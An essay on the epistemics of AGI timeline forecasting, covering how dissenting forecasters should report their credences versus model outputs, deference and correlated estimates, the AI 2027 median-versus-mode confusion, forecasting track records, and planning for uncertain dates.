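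Dang and Bright confine their proposal to what scientists tell other scientists. They hold statements to policy-makers and the public, such as the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to a different standard, and warn that confusing the two could lead to disastrous misunderstandings. AGI forecasts usually reach both audiences, because modellers post them online for one another and journalists and officials read the same posts.

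### "I put it at 20%"

When the journalist asked Larson how sure he was, he stopped advocating and gave a number that didn't help his theory much. If he had said 9 out of 10 to support the theory, he would have misled the journalist, and the customs of scientific debate would not have been an excuse.

"I put it at 20%" answers the journalist's question. On Fleisher's account, it seems to belong with the DNA result, because the field learns from it what a competent person concluded and takes her word for it. Others can ask for her reasons, but they can't usefully object that she isn't at 20%. They can check a model, though, whatever she privately thinks of it. Giving the number also makes people less likely to ask how confident she is, which is the one question that would expose the problem. Someone who hears her say that AGI won't arrive by 2032 may ask it, but someone who hears "20%" will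 think she has already answered.

The error then carries over into averages of forecasts. A newspaper might average four forecasts, three of which are 60%, 60% and 50%. If the fourth forecaster reports her real credence of 40%, the average is 52.5%. If she instead reports her own-evidence estimate of 20%, the average is 47.5%, and the headline changes from "more likely than not" to "less likely than not". Skipper and Steglich-Petersen's remedy is for the group to pool own-evidence estimates. That would make proper use of her 20%, but only if the other three had supplied the same kind of estimate.

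A minister may act on a forecaster's published probability. Suppose he is considering a retraining scheme that costs £30 million and will save £100 million if AGI arrives by the end of 2032, and nothing otherwise. The expected saving is £40 million at a probability of 40%, so he should go ahead, but only £20 million at 20%, so he should not. If the forecaster believes 40% but publishes 20% to liven up a debate among modellers, he will reject a scheme that was worth funding by her own estimate.

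A rough test for whether a sentence will mislead people in this way comes from a puzzle about Fleisher's theory. If Gerry may assert things she doesn't believe, she should be able to say "Dogs were domesticated twice, but I don't believe it", but that sounds absurd. Fleisher replies that it sounds wrong because nobody could rationally believe the whole sentence, and that saying it would also damage Gerry's advocacy. A defence lawyer who tells the court her client is innocent doesn't add that she doesn't believe it, even when everybody present can guess that she doesn't.

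The forecaster can test a sentence she plans to say by adding her real credence to it. "The chance is 20%" fails because "The chance is 20%, but I put it at 40%" sounds absurd, while "My model gives 20%" passes because she can add the same words without any oddity. Fleisher might let her use sentences that fail the test in a seminar, where everyone knows that researchers may argue for claims they don't believe, as defence lawyers do in court. Readers of a forecast usually don't know this, so outside the seminar she should keep to sentences that pass.

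### Saying whose number it is

Even a sincerely stated probability can mislead people if the speaker took it from someone else. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that only a small fraction of the people who reported AI timelines had worked out their own views. If so, people were treating one another's numbers as independent opinions when perhaps only ten people had produced them all. They would then become too confident, and might think their community had more or less settled the question.

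Evan Gaensbauer, commenting on the post, recalled a similar case from 2018. More than a dozen people had told him that AI would soon reach a certain level, because smart people they trusted were saying so. He spoke to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from others, and ultimately from Demis Hassabis. The prediction came true about a year later, but the dozen people who repeated it had together given him roughly one person's evidence.

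Clarke proposes that people who haven't formed their own view should say whom they are deferring to and how, and that anyone who asks for a timeline should also ask where it came from. In one of his sample answers, the speaker says she spent half an hour putting her own numbers into a well-known framework, got a median of 2030, and hasn't studied the framework enough to know whether she accepts its assumptions. In another, the speaker says she has no independent view and doesn't know whom to trust.

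Forecasters can't easily tell how independent their own views are. Another commenter pointed out that people often think a technical argument has persuaded them when they are really deferring to the person who made it. He also found that an independent impression and an all-things-considered view tend to blend over time. Forecasters will sometimes mislabel their views, but a rough label still gives readers more information than a date alone.

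The same approach works for a dissenter, who has more than one number and needs to say which is which.

| What she says | What her listeners learn |
|---|---|
| "I put it at 20%." | An overall credence she doesn't have |
| "I'm at 40%. My model gives 20%, but it may be wrong." | What the model implies and what she thinks herself |
| "I got 20% before I saw anyone else's forecast. Counting theirs, I'm at 40%." | Two estimates, which they can average separately |
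| "I'm going to argue for slow progress, because nobody else here is working on it." | That she is advocating, and why |
| "I haven't studied this, so I use my colleague's 60%." | That her 60% adds nothing to his |

The fourth sentence doesn't state her credence, which is fine until somebody asks for it. She is right to put the 40% first in the second sentence, because people who repeat a forecast tend to drop whatever comes after the first number.

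### The year in the title

The AI Futures Project learned this from *AI 2027*, which it published in April 2025. Many readers took the title as the date when its authors expected AGI. According to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 when the team began its first draft in January 2024, and he moved it in February 2025. Lifland's was 2038 when drafting began and had never been as early as 2027.

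The group describes 2027 as its modal year, the year it thought most likely. When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the mode can be years before the median. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest later or never. Her modal year is 2027, but her median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50%. She gives only a 23% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027, so "AI 2027" would be a very misleading summary of her forecast, even though it would be a defensible title for her scenario.

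Some of this was public from the start. The launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but that didn't help much. When the group published a new model with later dates, *Inc* ran a headline that began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027" and went on to say he was changing his timeline. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* said the authors had expected autonomous AI research by 2027, then reported Kokotajlo as saying that 2027 had been only a central estimate. He had actually written that the authors' timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published.

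The AI Futures Project objected that several newspapers had made it sound confident about 2027, and that some had compared its old mode with its new median. That comparison exaggerates the change. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, from 2028 to the end of 2030. Measuring from 2027 would add a year to that. Newspapers also mistook the default forecast on the group's website for Kokotajlo's, although the group had noted on the page that it used Lifland's settings.

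But the group accepted part of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently. It added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and changed the website's default. It now lists modal years and medians separately, and distinguishes its models' outputs from its forecasters' overall views. In January 2026, for example, Lifland's own median was about a year and a half later than his model's output for an Automated Coder, and about a year and a half earlier for AGI.

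None of this amounts to asserting a false credence. The group was describing in detail what a plausible path to very powerful AI would look like, while its readers wanted to know when these people expected it. Lifland still finds it hard to say how the two questions are related. In episode *50* (2026) of the AI research podcast AXRP, he said the team had tried to write down what it thought most likely on the big questions, and that it was debatable whether this meant the median or the mode for timelines. He said the details were much less likely, and recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs in the story end up with.

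Other critics objected to the forecasting model the group had published with the scenario. One said that it had very little empirical support and that the shape of an important growth curve was arbitrary. Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and that a graph they had posted on social media didn't show what the model typically predicted, but he didn't accept that this undermined the main conclusion. A revised version of the model had medians of 2029 and 2030 for the arrival of superhuman coders, but still gave a roughly 25–40% chance that they would arrive by the end of 2027.

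A reader then remarked that the forecast had at least made good propaganda, though its marketing was somewhat misleading. Lifland admitted that the extent to which the forecast relied on judgment in choosing parameters wasn't stated prominently. He hesitated to add a warning because outsiders might dismiss the model as useless, and he acknowledged that this could be motivated reasoning, which it probably was, at least in part. An advocate can reasonably leave her opponents to point out a theory's weaknesses, but people who take a forecast on trust need to know how much of it is judgment, even if knowing makes them trust it less.

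The scenario's boldness made it riskier than a vaguer story, but also easier to check. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group estimated that AI was progressing about 70–90% as fast as the scenario had predicted.

### Whether dissent has to be sincere

This candour may make a dissenter less useful. If the forecaster announces that her own estimate is 40% and then argues for slow progress, her colleagues may listen politely without changing anything. In experiments by Nemeth, Schulz-Hardt and their colleagues, genuine dissenters were more effective than devil's advocates. If only people who believe the dissenting view can provide the benefit, then group benefit is again a reason to hold that belief, and not only to argue for it.

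Fleisher denies that endorsement is a kind of role-play. Someone playing a role can drop it when the meeting ends, while an endorser keeps working on her theory when the evidence turns against it. She identifies with the theory, wants it to succeed, and feels sincere when she defends it. These differences should make her work better. Someone who has spent a year on bottlenecks will know objections that have never occurred to a colleague assigned to play the sceptic that morning.

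If a dissenter's colleagues know that she isn't convinced by her own conclusion, they may react to her as they would to a devil's advocate. Fleisher's remark that disowning a claim tends to undermine one's advocacy gives this some support. To settle the question, a study would have to give the same arguments to three kinds of speaker: one who believes the conclusion, one who has chosen to work on it without believing it, and one who was assigned it at random.

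In the meantime, the forecaster can argue for things she does believe. She may think that her colleague's model ignores the time projects spend waiting, that nobody has measured that time properly and that her own evidence points to 20%. She also thinks it more likely than not that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2032. If others on the panel disagree with her on these points, her dissent is genuine, and she can voice it honestly while keeping her forecast at 40%. Trouche and colleagues found with reasoning puzzles that a good argument can persuade people even when the person making it isn't confident.

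Sincerity may matter more to the speaker than to her audience. Buckwalter doubts that people could keep up months or years of research without thinking they were right about something. This needn't be a problem for the forecaster, who can be right about the waiting times and still be at 40%. But someone who assigns herself a position she finds wholly implausible may well work on it half-heartedly.

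The opposite danger has some experimental support. Plakias cites work by Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) on "advocacy bias", in which people told to defend a position become more convinced that it is true and worse at spotting its flaws. A sceptic appointed by a panel may therefore come to believe her assigned position because she has been arguing for it, and her probability estimates may become less accurate even as she becomes a better advocate.

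If a panel needs someone who sincerely believes the probability is low, it can invite one from outside. Many of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts would put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 20% or less, and they didn't reach that estimate to be useful to a panel whose members put it at 60%.

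## What a dissenting timeline forecaster may believe

A forecaster who wants to stay near 20% after hearing the others say 60% can't justify it by her panel's need for a sceptic. She needs a reason to think that she is more likely to be right than the disagreement suggests, or that the other forecasts contain less information than they seem to. She might have a better record, evidence that the others lack, or grounds to doubt that they are her peers, or she might have discovered that the others copied one another.

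### Evidence and competence

Suppose the forecaster has spent months studying a company's logs and found that its projects spend a quarter of their time waiting for experiments. Her colleague hasn't seen the logs, so his 60% doesn't account for this evidence of a later date. If she thinks this means her estimate deserves three times as much weight as his, her overall credence should be (3 × 20 + 60) / 4 = 30%. That is closer to her 20% than the equal-weight average of 40%, but she could stay at 20% only by giving his opinion no weight.

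This advantage may not last. If she shows him the logs and he still says 60%, she can no longer say they disagree because he hasn't seen them. He may also have evidence she lacks, as METR's evaluators have about Anthropic, so she should ask what he has seen before she gives her own view the extra weight.

She may also doubt that her colleague is her peer, provided her doubt doesn't depend on his answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published in 2026, lists several weaknesses of expert surveys, including framing effects and anchoring, in which people's answers drift towards a number they have just seen. If he chose 60% in two minutes, at the end of a questionnaire that kept mentioning 2030, she can discount his estimate, but she would have to discount an estimate of 10% just as much.

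Some facts about a forecaster are reasons both to trust and to doubt their forecast. An employee of an AI company may know about unpublished results, but he may also own shares that make him want to believe AGI will come early. The dissenting forecaster has built a bottleneck model and would like it to be right, so a stranger could discount her opinion much as the listener at the music contest discounted the father's.

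### What resolved forecasts show

A better track record would be a good reason to give a forecaster's view extra weight, but records in this field are short. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject specialists, partly to find out whether people's near-term accuracy is linked to their long-run forecasts, as its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall, so belonging to either group isn't enough to justify extra weight.

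Even 38 questions aren't many for comparing two forecasters. Suppose the right probability on every question is 40%, and one forecaster always says 40% while the other always says 20%. The first has a better Brier score by 0.04 on average. But on a single question, her score is better by 0.28 if the event happens and worse by 0.12 if it doesn't, so luck can easily hide the difference. The average gap would reach twice its standard error only after nearly a hundred unrelated questions. Questions about AI are also often related, because one year of fast progress can settle many of them in the same direction.

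Forecasting results so far should make people on both sides less confident. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had professional forecasters predict AI's scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they greatly underestimated the progress, and did so again in a second contest. Machine-learning experts underestimated it even more.

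Something similar happened more recently on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but a few problems made a large difference to the percentage.

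People who expected fast progress have also been wrong. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of the first year of its own *AI 2027* scenario, puts progress on the measurable predictions at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion.

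Other forecasters made the same two mistakes. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 forecast a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, when the actual figure was 81%, but they underestimated the AGI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Someone who quotes only one of these results can make the opposing camp look foolish.

It is also unclear how much a benchmark result should change an AGI timeline. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than people who expected it later. But someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still have a long timeline, because she thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland's timelines and those of Mechanize, an AI company.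 She could predict next year's scores perfectly, and that would still be little reason to trust her forecast for 2032.

### Nine colleagues and one source

Now put the forecaster on a panel with nine peers, all of whom say 60%. If each of them reached that figure independently and all ten estimates deserve equal weight, her overall credence should be

(20 + 9 × 60) / 10 = 56%

Suppose she then learns that none of the nine had worked out a figure. They had all read the same well-known forecast and adopted its 60%. The panel therefore has two estimates, hers and the one they copied, and her overall credence should be

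(20 + 60) / 2 = 40%

People often copy only in part, reading the same reports and then adjusting the number a little. Under a standard statistical formula, n equally accurate estimates are worth n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones if the errors of any two have correlation ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, nine colleagues count as 1.8. If her own error is independent of theirs, her overall credence should be (20 + 1.8 × 60) / 2.8, or about 46%. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the nine to the equivalent of five and gives her about 53%.

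She shouldn't be too quick to dismiss people who repeat a figure. Suppose each of the nine checked the source carefully before adopting its figure, and each had a 30% chance of noticing a serious mistake if there was one. If their checks were independent, the chance that all nine would miss such a mistake is 0.7⁹, or about 4%. Their agreement would then be good evidence that the source has no serious mistake, even though none of them made a forecast of their own.

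Averaging can also give independent colleagues too little weight. It works well when people have read roughly the same evidence but made different errors in judging it. If each of the nine had separate evidence, their combined case for early AGI could be much stronger than any one person's. For example, if everybody started from 50% and each colleague's evidence alone supported 60%, combining all nine colleagues' evidence with hers would give about 91%. So it matters a great deal whether the nine are independent, which she can't tell from their number alone.

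People are more likely to copy an opinion when a prominent person holds it. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* says that one bleak post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, contained no substantial arguments, and that a similar post by someone else would probably have had much less impact. If that is right, some of the people who became more pessimistic after reading the post were repeating Yudkowsky's opinion, and counting theirs separately counts his again.

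Forecasting methods can also be less independent than they look. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive in three ways, using the length of task AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. But the same forecasters chose the parameters for all three, and the group acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing, although Lifland had seen the output of a simple version of the programmer-speed method before he set his parameters for it. The agreement is some evidence for the dates, but weaker evidence than if three separate groups had reached them independently.

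The forecaster's discovery that her nine colleagues copied one source makes their agreement weaker evidence, so her estimate should be 40% rather than 56%. It also makes her independent work more useful to the panel, since nobody else is doing any, but this has no bearing on when AGI will arrive. If all nine had reached 60% separately, the panel might still need someone to test a model of slow progress. She could volunteer to do that, but her own estimate should still be 56%.

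### Whether to have a view at all

In 2026 people who follow AI forecasting argued online about whether they should form their own views on timelines. The case for deferring is that specialists have spent thousands of hours on the question, and a newcomer is unlikely to do better in a weekend. People also defer to experts about medicine and bridges without feeling that they have stopped thinking for themselves.

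But experts disagree about AGI, so someone who decides to defer still has to choose an expert. They might choose superforecasters for their past accuracy or the heads of AI companies for their inside information. Someone half-seriously suggested assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it and planning a career around the result. On average, that would be less accurate than using the mean of the forecasts, just as the two forecasters were less accurate when they held firm than when they met in the middle.

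Critics of deference also said that someone who copies a number doesn't know how to revise it when a new model comes out. This is a good argument about belief, because a copied 60% may be out of date when it matters without the copier noticing. Other arguments concerned inquiry. People who understand the reasons behind a forecast can do more useful work, and averages are more informative when the people in them have thought separately. Those are good reasons to produce an estimate from one's own evidence, but they don't show that anyone should believe it over a better-informed person's.

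One reply was that people overstate how much the lack of a clear authority matters. An amateur's own opinion deserves a little more weight when experts disagree than when they agree, but it doesn't become as good as theirs. A newcomer could sensibly work through one model to learn what would change its output, write down her own estimate, and then rely mostly on an average of specialists' forecasts. She would have an independent view, but her overall credence would depend little on it.

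### Two dissenters

A forecaster with a short timeline can be a dissenter too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Someone who agreed with those leaders would be in a minority on the panel. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half the total variation in the panel's forecasts, and individual experts' uncertainty accounted for the rest.

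The table shows what the forecaster can consistently believe and do, alongside an invented colleague from another panel. The colleague's own evidence supports 60%, but nine peers on that panel have each independently reached 20%. If he weights all ten estimates equally, his overall credence is (60 + 9 × 20) / 10 = 24%.

| | Long-timeline dissenter | Short-timeline dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Own-evidence estimate, AGI by end of 2032 | 20% | 60% |
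| Nine colleagues | 60%, all from one source | 20%, each reached independently |
| Overall credence | 40% | 24% |
| Model accepted for research | Waiting for experiments limits progress (gives 20%) | AI speeds up the research that improves AI (gives 70%) |
| Research chosen | Measuring how long projects wait | Measuring whether each speed-up brings the next one sooner |
| Claim made in public | "I'm at 40%. My model gives 20%." | "I'm at 24%. My model gives 70%." |
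| Fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if AGI arrives | £40 (odds of 3 to 2 against) | £24 (about 3.2 to 1 against) |

The long-timeline dissenter ends up thinking early AGI more likely than the short-timeline dissenter does, which is the opposite of what a reader who knew only their models would guess. They are dissenters because of where their own evidence points and what they work on. The short-timeline dissenter also has to be fairly doubtful about his model. It gives early AGI a 70% chance, so if he were more than 34% sure that it was accurate enough, his overall credence in early AGI would have to be above about 24% (0.34 × 0.7).

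The forecaster should bet according to her overall credence. Suppose somebody offers to buy or sell the £100 ticket at £30. If she used her model's 20%, she would sell and expect to make £10. But by her overall credence the ticket is worth £40, so selling would lose her £10 on average. She should buy it, even if she has been arguing for slow progress. She might reasonably pay less than £40 if she thinks money will be worth less to her after AGI arrives, or that the other person may never pay. And if the person selling at £30 is well informed, his willingness to sell is further evidence she should consider before agreeing.

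### Planning for an unlikely date

Someone may plan for a date without expecting AGI to arrive then. A charity might think AI research is unlikely to be fully automated by the end of 2027 and still prepare for that, because its work could do more good if it happened.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines when this makes sense. It uses "leverage" for how much good someone could expect to do if a given timeline turned out to be right. A planner has to multiply leverage by the probability of that timeline. For work meant to stop AI systems from seizing control, the expected benefit of planning for a scenario is then

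probability of the scenario × reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Many people favour planning for short timelines because a takeover would be more likely and fewer people would have had time to work on preventing it. Forethought thinks they overlook how much preventing a takeover would be worth. It is worth more if society goes on to do well afterwards, which may depend on how much time society has had to prepare.

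Two contributors roughly estimated this term by multiplying four probabilities: that a tiny group doesn't gain control of nearly everything, that the world avoids other catastrophes, that enough people with good values have power, and that people reflect and bargain well enough to act on those values. One contributor's figures for automation by the end of 2027 were 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50, or about 0.21. For 2035 they were 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55, or about 0.27. A successful effort is worth 29% more in the later scenario on these figures, and 54% more on the other contributor's.

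So if the two scenarios were equally likely, someone should plan for 2027 only if she could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more in that scenario than in the 2035 one on the first set of figures, or 54% more on the second. If she gives the 2027 scenario a 20% chance and the 2035 scenario 40%, she would have to be able to reduce the risk by about 2.6 times as much (2 × 1.29) on the first set, and about 3.1 times as much on the second. A researcher who already works with the leading companies, and whose influence will fade as governments take over, could meet that threshold.

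Forethought therefore gives different advice to different people. It thinks experienced people who can start work immediately should plausibly focus on shorter timelines. Funders should plan for a date closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and they may later be able to pay for large amounts of AI labour. For people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, it tentatively suggests planning for around 2045.

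The numbers behind this are weak. Forethought calls the piece a rough research note, and its contributors describe several of their figures as guesses they can't fully explain. They say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made the short timeline look best. The comparison with 2045 depends heavily on their worry that China will have more influence by then, which other people may weigh differently. The formula is more useful than the estimates, because a planner can use it to see which quantities she has to compare.

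In a 2026 online discussion of "broad timelines", people argued over how to plan when the range of plausible dates for AGI is wide. Some wanted most people to prepare for early AGI, partly because it is easier to plan for a world much like the present one, and because such work usually remains useful if AGI comes later. Others worried that people concerned about AI were already neglecting projects that take years, such as founding a research field or training students. The forecaster can roughly estimate how her timeline affects such a project. If the project will produce its benefits at the end of 2032 and is worthless once AGI arrives, it keeps 60% of its value at her overall credence of 40% in AGI by then, compared with 80% at a credence of 20%. Moving from 20% to 40% therefore cuts the project's expected value by a quarter, which matters but will often not change which project is best.

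A group can also divide up the dates. Ten people who share one forecast can have some members prepare for 2027 and others for 2040, just as they can divide their research between two hypotheses. But if the ones preparing for 2027 write "we assume AGI arrives next year" at the top of their plan, outsiders may take it for a forecast and start copying it, so they should add how likely they think that is. (For Lifland's group, 2027 is no longer an unlikely date to plan for.)

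### Deciding in advance when to give way

A dissenter can nearly always explain away an unwelcome result after seeing it. She can make this harder by writing down in advance which results, by what dates, would change her mind, and by how much.

The forecaster's bottleneck model predicts that whole projects will speed up by much less than individual tasks. Suppose a quarter of a project's time is spent waiting, and by the end of 2027 AI has made the rest of the work five times as fast. Her model then gives an overall speed-up of 1 / (0.25 + 0.75/5), or 2.5 times, while a model with no bottleneck gives five. She decides in advance that a measured speed-up above 3.5 times will count against her model. Because measurements are imprecise, she gives such a result a 10% chance if her model is accurate enough and a 60% chance if it isn't.

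She starts out 50% confident in the model and puts the chance of AGI at 60% if the model is wrong, so her overall credence in AGI is 40%. If the result is above 3.5, her confidence in the model falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or about 14%, and her overall credence rises to 54%. If the result is 3.5 or lower, her confidence in the model rises to 69% and her overall credence falls to 32%.

She thinks the first result has a 35% chance and the second 65%, and 0.35 × 54 + 0.65 × 32 comes to about 40%. Whatever indicator she chooses, the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely each is, has to equal the credence she has now. If every result she can imagine would move her towards a later date, either she has set up the test wrongly or she should have moved already.

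Some forecasters have published indicators like this. When the AI Futures Project graded its scenario in early 2026, it listed the indicators it would watch for the rest of the year and the end-of-year values that *AI 2027* implied. These included AI making software research 1.9 times as fast, a leading company with $55 billion in annualized revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation, and AI completing coding tasks of about three working weeks 80% of the time. The speed-up in research was then well behind the scenario. The doubling that Lifland and his colleagues inferred at Anthropic in October would put that indicator close to its end-of-year value, if the two figures measure the same thing. A sceptic who had relied on the early grading would have to concede something. She could still cite Naam's measure of research tasks at OpenAI, but it would be more convincing if she had named it before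 the results came in.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviews an essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It also states what evidence would reverse each verdict. A forecast with several parts can partly fail like this long before its final date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. It gives the company some credit for predicting anything, but asks for clearer definitions and intermediate predictions.

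An indicator can stop being useful before it has settled any disagreement about timelines. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecast that the length of task AI could complete on METR's tests would double about every 170 days for the next two years or so, which is a little over fourfold a year. Anyone could check that forecast while the tests were hard enough. But the paper also predicted that good tests of the longest tasks wouldn't exist, and that the measure would mean little beyond tasks of about a month. A dissenting forecaster should therefore name a replacement in advance or choose an indicator without this limit, such as how long projects wait for computing power.

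She should update her overall credence as soon as a result comes in or she learns that her nine colleagues worked independently after all, but she can be slower to abandon the model. At 14%, the model may still be worth another month of work if the data are already on her computer, but probably not another year of negotiating for access to more logs.
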